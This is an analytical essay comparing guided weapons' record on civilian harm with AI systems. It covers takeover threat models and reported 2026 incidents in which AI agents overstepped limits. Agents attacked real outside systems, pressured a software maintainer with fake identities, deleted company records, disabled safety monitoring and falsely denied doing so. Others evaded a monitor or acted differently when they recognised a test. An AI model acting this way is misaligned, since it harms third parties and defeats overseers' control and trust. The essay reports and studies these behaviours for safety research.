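Military lawyers object to judging a bomb by its weight. According to a Lieber Institute article, one type of 2,000-pound bomb holds only about 550 pounds of explosive in a hardened case. With a delayed fuse, it can bury itself before exploding, which can put people nearby at less risk than a smaller bomb that explodes on the surface. A 250-pound guided bomb contains only 50 pounds of explosive and comes in a version designed to scatter fewer fragments. But the article acknowledges that modern guided weapons can still cause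 extensive, and possibly excessive, harm to civilians.

The UN's human rights office criticised six Israeli strikes in crowded areas. Israel replied that large weapons were often the only ones that would work, and that the UN lacked the military expertise and the facts to judge. Outsiders do have trouble checking whether a strike was proportionate, because the attacker usually keeps the expected military gain secret. That secrecy also makes it hard to confirm Israel's claim about large weapons.

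Most deaths from a strike on a fighter's home would count as foreseen but unintended, however high the limit. The case is less clear for "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Bales and Mutschler argue that attacks on them blur the line between defeating an enemy and destroying the place where it lives. If the purpose was to put pressure on the population, the destruction was deliberate, and better accuracy or foresight would not have reduced it.

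### Deliberate harm in Ukraine

Russia says its strikes on Ukraine's power grid hit facilities that support the Ukrainian military, while Bales and Mutschler see them as precise attacks meant to coerce civilians. They write that Azerbaijan similarly attacked things civilians need to survive in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region it fought over with Armenia, and that the Syrian and Russian governments did the same in Syria.

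Small drones in Kherson province provide a clearer case, because many of the attacks involved no military target. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity there by hunting civilians with drones. The drones were highly accurate, and their video let the operators see whom they were attacking. These operators used both capabilities to kill civilians, though the same capabilities would help a careful operator spare bystanders. Russia denies targeting civilians.

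These deaths were intended, so they do not count towards H and cannot show whether accurate weapons cause fewer accidents. But they do show that a low accident rate is poor evidence that civilians are safe.

### The United States since 2025

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, after a mistaken drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that about 200 people worked on it. Before an attack, they mapped where civilians lived, and afterwards they studied what had gone wrong. They also kept lists of places that nobody was allowed to strike.

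Former staff told ProPublica that the Trump administration had eliminated about 90 percent of this work. The team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one, then regained a few for the war with Iran. Current and former officials said the administration had also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and widened the categories of permitted targets. Critics of the 2022 plan had argued that the law and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could slow commanders down. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators in 2025 that he wanted to make the plan's ideas "part of our culture".

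In Somalia, monitors recorded 21 American strikes in 2024, which killed 189 people, and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, which killed up to 359. Strikes increased about sixfold while deaths nearly doubled, so deaths per strike fell from 9 to about 3. This looks like Afghanistan after 2016, but the death totals include the fighters the Americans were trying to kill, so we can't calculate a rate of unintended harm from them.

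The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians worldwide in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The count excludes everyone killed in its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. They were the targets, so most of their deaths would not be accidents, though whether they were lawful targets is disputed. Because the Pentagon has undercounted before, the total is more useful as a minimum than as a measure of the new policy.

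On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) recounts that President Trump blamed Iran, but within two weeks a preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible. The missile was an American Tomahawk, and the target data were out of date. The school stood a few yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the base, but maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013.

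A more accurate missile would have hit the same school. The failure was in checking the target, and there were already procedures for that. The New York Times (2026) reported that intelligence officers are supposed to verify old target data with newer imagery. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that such imagery is only the first step. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old data, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the software that the military used to develop targets.

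In a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, an official described the strike as accidental and said the failures behind it went back years. That makes it hard to blame the staff cuts alone. Public maps had marked the school for years before the 2022 plan, and the error went uncorrected while the plan was at full strength. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school, and cited an LA Times report on specific technical failures behind the strike.

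Former staff still think the abolished teams could have caught the mistake, because updating the no-strike list before a campaign was part of their job. According to a summary in a newsletter critical of the administration (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*), Bloomberg later reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as well as the old intelligence. Cooper had said in May that the investigation was nearly finished, and in July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released the review in September, so outsiders could not check how much each failure had contributed.

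## How far the comparison between weapons and AI holds

People decide whether to attack with a guided weapon, and the weapon carries out the decision. An AI system can be used in the same way, but it can also choose how to carry out a task and how much to do along the way. Some researchers expect future systems to pursue goals that nobody gave them. How far the evidence from guided weapons applies to an AI system therefore depends on how much the system decides for itself.

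### Three roles for an AI system

A tool produces a result that a person then uses or ignores, like software that marks possible targets on a satellite image. Nearly all the findings about weapons also apply to tools. Better software marks fewer wrong buildings, but it doesn't update an old map or lower the number of civilian deaths a commander will accept. People are also tempted to use more results when each one takes little effort to produce, so staff who once studied one target a day may approve fifty. The measure of accuracy applies less well to tools. Engineers can find a bomb's typical miss distance by dropping it repeatedly on a test range, but a tool's error rate depends on what people ask of it.

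A delegated agent receives a goal from a person and chooses the means. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives an example from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. The testers told the model to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. Without anyone suggesting it, the model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and started a new copy of the program with a command to print the text.

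The closest military counterpart of a delegated agent is an air crew or a junior commander. People can forbid an agent certain means, much as rules of engagement forbid certain weapons and targets. An agent can also carry out a mistaken instruction perfectly, as the missile at Minab did. But while the number of uses, N, grew for weapons when governments and commanders approved more strikes, a delegated agent can increase N within a single task. A person who asks it to arrange a conference may set off ten emails or ten thousand, so counting only assigned tasks would miss most of that activity.

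An agent with its own goals is more like the government that orders a war, so findings about accuracy are little help in predicting what it would do. Evidence about what makes leaders care about civilian deaths is more relevant, but governments consist of people, most of whom care at least slightly about strangers and have to worry about voters, allies or enemies. Grace points out that even very bad people usually do little harm because it isn't in their interest, and thinks that in a more capable agent, such incentives would probably keep a narrower range of values from leading to harm. The evidence on weapons includes no government that was wholly indifferent to people and had nothing to fear from anyone.

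The boundaries between these roles are blurred. Grace describes a spectrum that begins with an ordinary thermostat and ends with a system that builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. She suspects customers will want systems well short of that extreme, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Yudkowsky expects the market to favour persistence, because a developer whose AI gives up too easily to solve hard problems will build another. Grace's point seems stronger for jobs such as tidying a house, and Yudkowsky's for scientific research, where customers can't list the necessary steps in advance.

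### When an agent avoids harm

A small model shows how capability and concern for others work together. Suppose an action would do bystanders a harm of size d, and w is again how much the agent minds that harm. Avoiding it would cost the agent c, in time, money or anything else it wants. The agent avoids the harm when

w × d > c

If d is 10 and w is 0.1, the agent will accept a loss of up to 1 to spare the bystanders. If the harmless method means a loss of 20, it harms them. If better planning cuts that loss to 0.5, it spares them. Its values are the same in both cases, though it may look kinder in the second.

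If w is zero, the left side is zero, so lowering c doesn't help while c stays above zero. An indifferent agent takes the harmless option only when c is negative, meaning that option takes fewer resources than the harmful one. Guided bombs often made c negative, because destroying one target with them took fewer resources than bombing the district around it.

The scale of activity can grow at the same time. Suppose the agent carries out N tasks, each of which threatens a harm of d, and the costs of avoiding these harms are spread evenly between zero and a maximum of m. The agent avoids the cheap ones, so total harm is

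H = N × d × (1 − w × d/m)

until w × d reaches m, after which the agent avoids every harm. In the table, d is 10, and each step up in capability lowers m and multiplies the number of tasks by ten. The numbers are invented.

| Weight on harm (w) | 100 tasks, m = 20 | 1,000 tasks, m = 4 | 10,000 tasks, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 975 | 8,750 | 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 950 | 7,500 | 0 |
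| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The total harm done by the agent with a weight of 0.1 grows almost eightfold before it falls to zero. At the middle stage, this agent does nearly as much harm as the agent with a weight of 0.05, and an observer could easily mistake one for the other. After one more step in capability, the first agent's total harm is zero and the second's is 50,000. So a trend in total harm can be a poor guide to what comes next, even when the agents' values don't change.

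The model is too optimistic in one respect, because greater capability doesn't always lower c, the burden of sparing someone. That burden includes the effort of finding another way and the value of whatever the agent gives up. A more capable agent needs less effort to find another way, but it may give up more, since it can do more with the same land or energy.

### Would an indifferent AI leave people alone?

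In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI risk researcher Nate Soares responds to people who expect a very capable AI to ignore humanity because Earth is a tiny part of the solar system. His response assumes the AI is truly indifferent, with w at zero.

Soares argues that the AI could use both the Sun and the Earth, provided that harvesting the Earth yielded more energy than it took. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of living matter releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. This gain would come only once, but it would be reason enough for an indifferent AI. Even without harvesting the Earth, the AI could kill everyone by surrounding the Sun with energy collectors and letting the Earth freeze. People who had built one superintelligent AI might also build another, so removing them could be easier than guarding against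 a rival.

Yudkowsky calculates that an AI collecting the Sun's energy would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it by leaving a gap in its collectors for the sunlight that reaches Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a stranger's project, but Yudkowsky argues that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

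People might hope to buy the sunlight by working for the AI. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade in hot dogs and buns cuts one country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the law applies only if both countries continue to exist. People might produce less of what the AI wants than the AI could produce with their sunlight, just as a horse's work was sometimes worth less than its hay after cars arrived.

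Paul Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's post that an AI might spare people because it would give up so little by doing so. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they doubt exist. Since training tends to produce messy preferences, he saw no basis for confidence that an AI wouldn't care about people at all. On his estimate, c in the model is so close to zero that almost any positive w would be enough for the AI to spare them.

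Soares answered that his post covered only complete indifference, and that he hadn't thought much about other cases. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humans, much as people who set out to preserve nature might also redesign it to stop wild animals suffering.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI that gives a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. In the model, this is a problem with d, the AI's measure of harm. An AI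 that sees no harm in replacing people with happier copies will replace them however much weight it gives to harm.

These examples show that slight concern can go badly wrong, but not that it usually would. Nearly everyone objects to being killed or remade, so an AI that gave some weight to people's own objections would avoid the worst of these outcomes. The remaining disagreement is about how likely training is to produce that kind of concern, which can't be determined from the price of sunlight.

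How much an AI would give up by leaving some resources for people is also less clear than it looks. If an AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy. An AI that wanted every extra galaxy as much as the first would give one up only if it cared about people more than it wanted a galaxy, but an AI that set aside a fixed share of its wealth for minor concerns, as people often do, would find the same loss trivial.

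In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate the odds of different outcomes if AIs seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would ultimately control. He sees about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to accept this, but a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. An AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, several AIs might be racing each other so that none could slow down, or sparing people might be such a minor priority that no AI ever got round to it, as often happens to minor priorities in human organisations.

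The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is roughly 70 percent (0.85 × 0.8). With other causes of death included, Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance of human extinction after a takeover, and expects about half of all people to die on average. These are guesses from notes he describes as low-effort, but they are useful because they separate the causes. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 of the 25 percentage points, and the rest come from AIs that kill to win power or actively want people dead.

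Greater capability could reduce the number of people an AI kills to take power, even if it cared about nobody. Christiano and Greenblatt both expect a weaker AI to have more reason to kill, because it would be less sure of winning without doing so. A much stronger one might take control with few deaths, just as an accurate bomber can destroy a factory without destroying the district around it. But once the AI was in control, people's survival would again depend on whether it cared about them.

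*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that greater capability makes it easier to eliminate a rival, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine which an AI would choose. People could probably wipe out jellyfish, for example, but swimming somewhere else is easier. That part of the argument fits the model. The essay then infers that AI will probably leave people unharmed, because most relationships between species are harmless. That inference gives humanity's relationship with an obscure plankton the same weight as its relationship with a rainforest animal whose home it cleared. As human activity expanded, many rainforest species were in the way, and the essay concedes that human indifference has badly harmed them.

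### Where AI differs from a weapon

Some differences between AI and weapons give reason for optimism:

- Developers can train an AI to mind harm, which nobody can do with a bomb. In the model, that means raising w. Grace adds that training need not hit a single point, because people's own values differ and an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than rule by other humans.
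- An AI can decline a task, ask a question or stop halfway. An agent that kept watching could break off if a civilian walked into danger, which is impossible with a bomb already on its way. But a system that can refuse a harmful order may also refuse a correction.
- Copies of an AI can share what they learn. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes AIs that learn in parallel on a massive scale and merge the results into one mind. American commanders in Iraq in 2003 had no working system for learning from failed strikes.

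Other differences make AI harder to keep safe:

- Copying an AI costs very little. American bombing in Afghanistan took three years to grow more than fivefold, and each weapon needed a factory, an aircraft and a crew. The number of AI agents could grow much faster, before anyone had measured the harm each one does.
- Copies also share flaws. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models. Suppose each of a thousand systems has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail each day. If they share one flaw, there are 99 quiet days on average for every day when all thousand fail together. The average is the same, but hospitals and power grids can cope with ten failures much more easily than with a thousand.
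- AI can act faster than people can check its work, and hurried decisions were behind many of the civilian deaths from air strikes. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but neither side of it has an agreed measure. Nobody can yet say by how much it is growing.
- An AI's goals are hard to check. The authors of If Anyone Builds It warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, because it may behave differently once it has more options. Yudkowsky makes the same point about an easygoing friend who shows no wish to rule the world. Nobody has ever offered him the chance.

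The ability to train an AI to care is probably the most important of these differences, because no amount of capability can make up for a w of zero. But its value depends on whether developers can check the result. If they can't tell a w of 0.1 from a w of 0.05, they don't know which row of the table describes the system.

### A thin sample

Air forces have carried out tens of thousands of strikes with guided weapons, which sounds like plenty of evidence. But strikes in the same campaign share commanders, rules, intelligence and terrain, so each new one adds little. Statisticians estimate the number of independent observations that such a sample is worth with the formula

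n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where n is the total number of strikes, k is the number in each campaign, and r measures how alike strikes in the same campaign are, from 0 to 1. With 10,000 strikes divided equally among five campaigns and an r of 0.1, the sample is worth only about 50 independent strikes. Doubling the number of strikes in every campaign would leave the answer at about 50. Only more campaigns would help much.

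Even the campaigns aren't independent. The United States led or took part in those in Kosovo, Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Pakistan, often with the same kinds of aircraft and many of the same procedures. Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates add only a few more wars. If American practices changed for a reason unrelated to accuracy, such as a scandal or a new president, the change could affect several campaigns at once and be mistaken for a general law.

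Guided weapons are also only one technology, and others have had different results. Growth in gallbladder surgery offset about half of the safety gain in Maryland, while Formula One drivers seem to have offset all of the gain in their sport. The offset for another technology might fall within that range or outside it.

The history of weapons provides the least evidence about foresight, the ability that matters most to the optimists' case. Guided bombs mainly got better at hitting a chosen point. Surveillance improved too, but people still had to interpret the pictures and predict who would be hurt.

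## What the record of AI systems shows

AI agents, unlike bombs, have to predict what their own actions will do. By late 2026, developers and outside testers had published many figures on how much harm these systems cause per use and how their use is growing, and had described the worst cases. Many of these figures come from Anthropic, which publishes a long testing report, called a system card, with new versions of its Claude models. The evidence is therefore often a company's account of its own product.

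### Destructive actions in tests

Anthropic built a test around tasks that are hard to finish without causing damage. A model takes over a half-finished job on a simulated computer system, under time pressure and with nobody to ask for guidance. It fails if it takes a destructive step without permission, such as disrupting other users' work, or if it gives up before looking properly for a safe solution. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, acted destructively in 0.3 percent of cases and gave up too soon in another 0.5 percent. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card, gives the combined failure rates for two earlier models, taken from Anthropic's chart.

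| Model | Destructive or gave up too soon |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |

The combined rate fell about 30-fold. The test also penalises giving up, so a model can't score well by refusing to do anything.

Optimists would predict this result, because a more skilled model should find safe solutions more often, but Anthropic was also changing how it trained the models. Its staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents while using Mythos Preview in their own work, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped all similar evaluations that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response and judged the final version greatly improved. The versions were presumably similar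 in ability, so the improvement is better evidence that training reduces unintended harm than that capability does.

In some tests, Mythos Preview did worse than older models. When outside testers placed models partway through an attempt to undermine safety research, Mythos Preview continued the attempt in 7 to 12 percent of cases, depending on the version, compared with 3 to 4 percent for older models. In a simulated market where testers told models to pursue only their assigned goal, an early version of Mythos Preview threatened to cut off a competitor's supplies so it could dictate prices. The testers had set up the harmful direction or the narrow goal, and the more capable model pursued it further.

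### Driverless cars

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver through June 2026. It found that they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*).

Driverless taxis may lead to some extra trips, but these are unlikely to cancel a gain that large. With injury crashes per mile at 18 percent of the human rate, people would have to travel about 5.6 times as far (1/0.18) before total injury crashes returned to their old level.

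Waymo's figure compares its cars with human drivers, so it doesn't show whether each new version of the software is safer than the last. The cars' aims also stay fixed as their skill improves, because passengers choose only the destination and the company trains the cars to follow traffic law. This makes driving, like surgery, a favourable case for the optimists.

A fault could also affect the whole fleet without showing up in the average. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. When cars run the same software, they can all make the same mistake, but the company can also take all of them off the freeway at once.

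### Advice that is risky to follow

Advice can improve and still be dangerous to follow. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 messages from imaginary people whose circumstances limit what they can do, such as refugees without papers or workers who can't leave an employer. The messages only hint at these limits. They scored the replies of 15 AI models from 1 to 5 on several measures, including whether the person could act on the advice and how safe it would be to follow, with higher scores meaning safer advice.

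| Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model | Change in whether advice is usable | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.49 |

Within the Claude and Gemini families, advice became much more usable but barely safer, if at all. The GPT models' advice did become safer, mainly because it was less likely to lead to injury, arrest or death. It improved much less on social harm, such as punishment by a family or an employer.

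In many of the failures, models did not foresee the consequences of their advice. For example, when a North Korean teenager asked about a suspicious device, models suggested contacting the local authorities. Models were usually better at recognising a person's situation than at working out what that situation allowed. The models with the best overall scores also had the widest gap between how caring their advice sounded and how safe it was, so users can't rely on tone to judge whether advice is safe.

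Across all 15 models, though, safety seems to rise with ability at first and then level off. The four weakest scored only about 2 for safety, and most of the others scored between 2.5 and 3.1. Another AI model assigned the scores, which agreed well with the judgments of people from the regions concerned, but nobody measured what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

### Wider use and less supervision

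Comparing Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountain guide, Anthropic gives several reasons why its best-aligned model could also carry the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it misunderstands a request or acts on a bad motive, especially if it is as good at cybersecurity as Mythos Preview. It often solves problems in ways the average user finds unintuitive, so a casual check is less likely to catch a mistake. And because it usually succeeds, people have good reason to give it more freedom and watch it less closely.

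Anthropic's own staff responded to the safety gain by using Mythos Preview broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than they had given earlier models. Conetta and Lewis argued that commanders who trust accurate bombs respond in the same way, but here the account comes from the organisation that made the choice. Anthropic hasn't published how much its use grew, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the safety gain this growth offset.

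Through monitoring, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses during internal work, and many of those attempts were ineffective. But at a rate of 0.01 percent, a hundred million responses would still include 10,000 attempts.

Anthropic's risk ratings take into account how its models are used. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible", meaning the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The update would consider harm very unlikely from models that couldn't reliably do complex technical work and that people checked closely,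 but more likely from models that did the work of senior staff with little oversight. These ratings exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, and they are expert judgments, so a higher rating doesn't mean that harm has increased. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic said its rating reflected greater uncertainty.

Some critics doubt that the model was so well aligned. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, relays an objection from Nate Soares that training may have removed the warning signs of misalignment without removing the misalignment itself. If so, the model might be no more careful than less capable ones, only better at looking careful.

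The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes a sharp increase in the deployment of AI agents in 2025, while the agents also became more autonomous.

Criminals have increased their use of AI too. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said these were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of existing kinds of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

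The attackers meant to do this damage, so it doesn't count as unintended harm. But the attacks are clear evidence that people do more of something when AI makes it easier. The total could rise without the attacks becoming more sophisticated.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 2026, mostly while developers or governments were testing them. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hard cybersecurity exercise. It allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer refused the code, and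 AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). If both models were equally prone to such actions and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so the unsanctioned actions in some of the nine runs may have resulted from an earlier run.

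In September, Anthropic described four similar incidents from its own tests, in which its models attacked outside systems during exercises that should have had no internet connection. Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name and deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased research model stopped after recognising that its target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and the model went on to attack a third party.

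In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Anthropic, 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). Even a relatively weak model can take such actions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which police systems marked as spam.

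By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian government health data portal. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

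The known damage from these incidents was small. That was partly luck, since AISI says that worse damage was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on alert people rather than technical barriers. A short list of small incidents also can't show how large the worst case might be.

### Recognising harm and holding back

These incidents allow a direct test of whether foresight brings restraint. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 attack from a point just after the model had found the real company's systems, and varied what the model could see. With nothing changed, the model kept acting against the company in 69 percent of replays. Adding a record that showed the business had existed for years left the rate at 67 percent. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading without changing anything. When the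 model was told directly that access was prohibited, it stopped every time.

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof made no difference. It had treated the attack as allowed, and a clear rule corrected that. The model's ability was the same in every replay, just as the weapons in Afghanistan stayed the same when the rules for air strikes changed.

Mythos 5 responded less well when Anthropic edited the record of its attack to make it clearer that real people could get hurt. The model acknowledged the danger more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the same model, asked separately, often answered that attacking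 would be harmful.

This counts against the view that a more intelligent system will hold back because it understands more. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm and still go ahead. Another possible explanation is that a model can answer a direct question correctly but fail to raise the same question in the middle of a long task. That failure would be closer to poor judgment than to a bad aim. Anthropic found signs of something in between, which it calls biased reasoning, where the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in the AISI test, the agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but still treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

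### Newer models in the same situation

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise, with no permitted way to succeed, and tested eight models on it. A run counted as severely harmful if, for example, the model deceived a person or broke into an outside system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
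| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% |

The models' rates of harmful action don't rise or fall steadily with capability. Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at cybersecurity as Mythos 5 but acted harmfully far less often. It is also much better at cybersecurity than Opus 5, but the two models acted harmfully at nearly the same rate. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement since Mythos 5. In a separate experiment, more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model hadn't trained for.

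The ranking also conflicts with Anthropic's earlier assessments. Before release, Anthropic had judged Sonnet 5 less aligned than its more capable recent models, yet Sonnet 5 did best here. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but here Opus 4.8's rate was nearly twice that of Opus 4.7. Anthropic had also rated Mythos 5 about equal to Opus 4.8 on alignment and had not anticipated a result like 82 percent. How safe a model looks evidently depends heavily on the situation, so the thirtyfold improvement in the April test may not carry over to other tasks.

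The percentages are probably higher than the rates in ordinary work, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real users give an agent an impossible task with unclear permissions.

### Why counts of incidents show no trend

OpenAI's 19 cases could reflect either a rising or a falling rate of incidents, because a list of incidents doesn't show how many tasks the agents did. Suppose a company publishes 5 cases one year and 20 the next. If its agents did a million tasks in the first year and ten million in the second, the rate fell by 60 percent, from 5 per million to 2. If they did a million tasks in both years, the rate quadrupled.

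Choosing the denominator is also difficult. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which comprised six runs, by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. If each record is one run, that is about one in 23,500. A later search of 481 million records of many kinds found the same three incidents, a fourth that Anthropic had discovered in the meantime, and nothing else as severe. That makes seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of those records came from tasks in which a model was unlikely to attack outside systems. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model could reach such systems and had a reason to attack them, but nobody has published that number.

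Counts of incidents also rise when people look harder. Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search, even though it had happened in January. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Incidents could be even harder to detect with a more capable agent, because people may not recognise what it has done. In a test, one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems missed the Mythos 5 case because of the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated, though other monitors would have caught it.

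The cluster of cases from mid-2026 is weak evidence that agents became more dangerous that summer, because developers were also giving agents longer tasks and more access, and after the first disclosures they had a strong reason to search their records. Military death counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. Khan and Gopal found many more civilian deaths in Iraq once they visited the bombed sites.

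### Models that notice tests

A controlled test has a known denominator, but a model that recognises it as a test may behave differently from how it would behave at work. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, t its rate of harmful actions in those runs, and r its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The measured rate is

q × t + (1 − q) × r

The figure that matters is r. The table below uses invented numbers, with r fixed at 4 percent and only the model's ability to spot tests changing.

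| Behaviour in recognised tests | Measured rate if it recognises 10% | Measured rate if it recognises 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Never harmful (t = 0%) | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| More harmful, because nothing seems real (t = 40%) | 7.6% | 25.6% |

The model appears to become much safer in the first row and much more dangerous in the second, although its behaviour in real situations hasn't changed. Spotting a test is an ability, so this distortion could grow as models improve.

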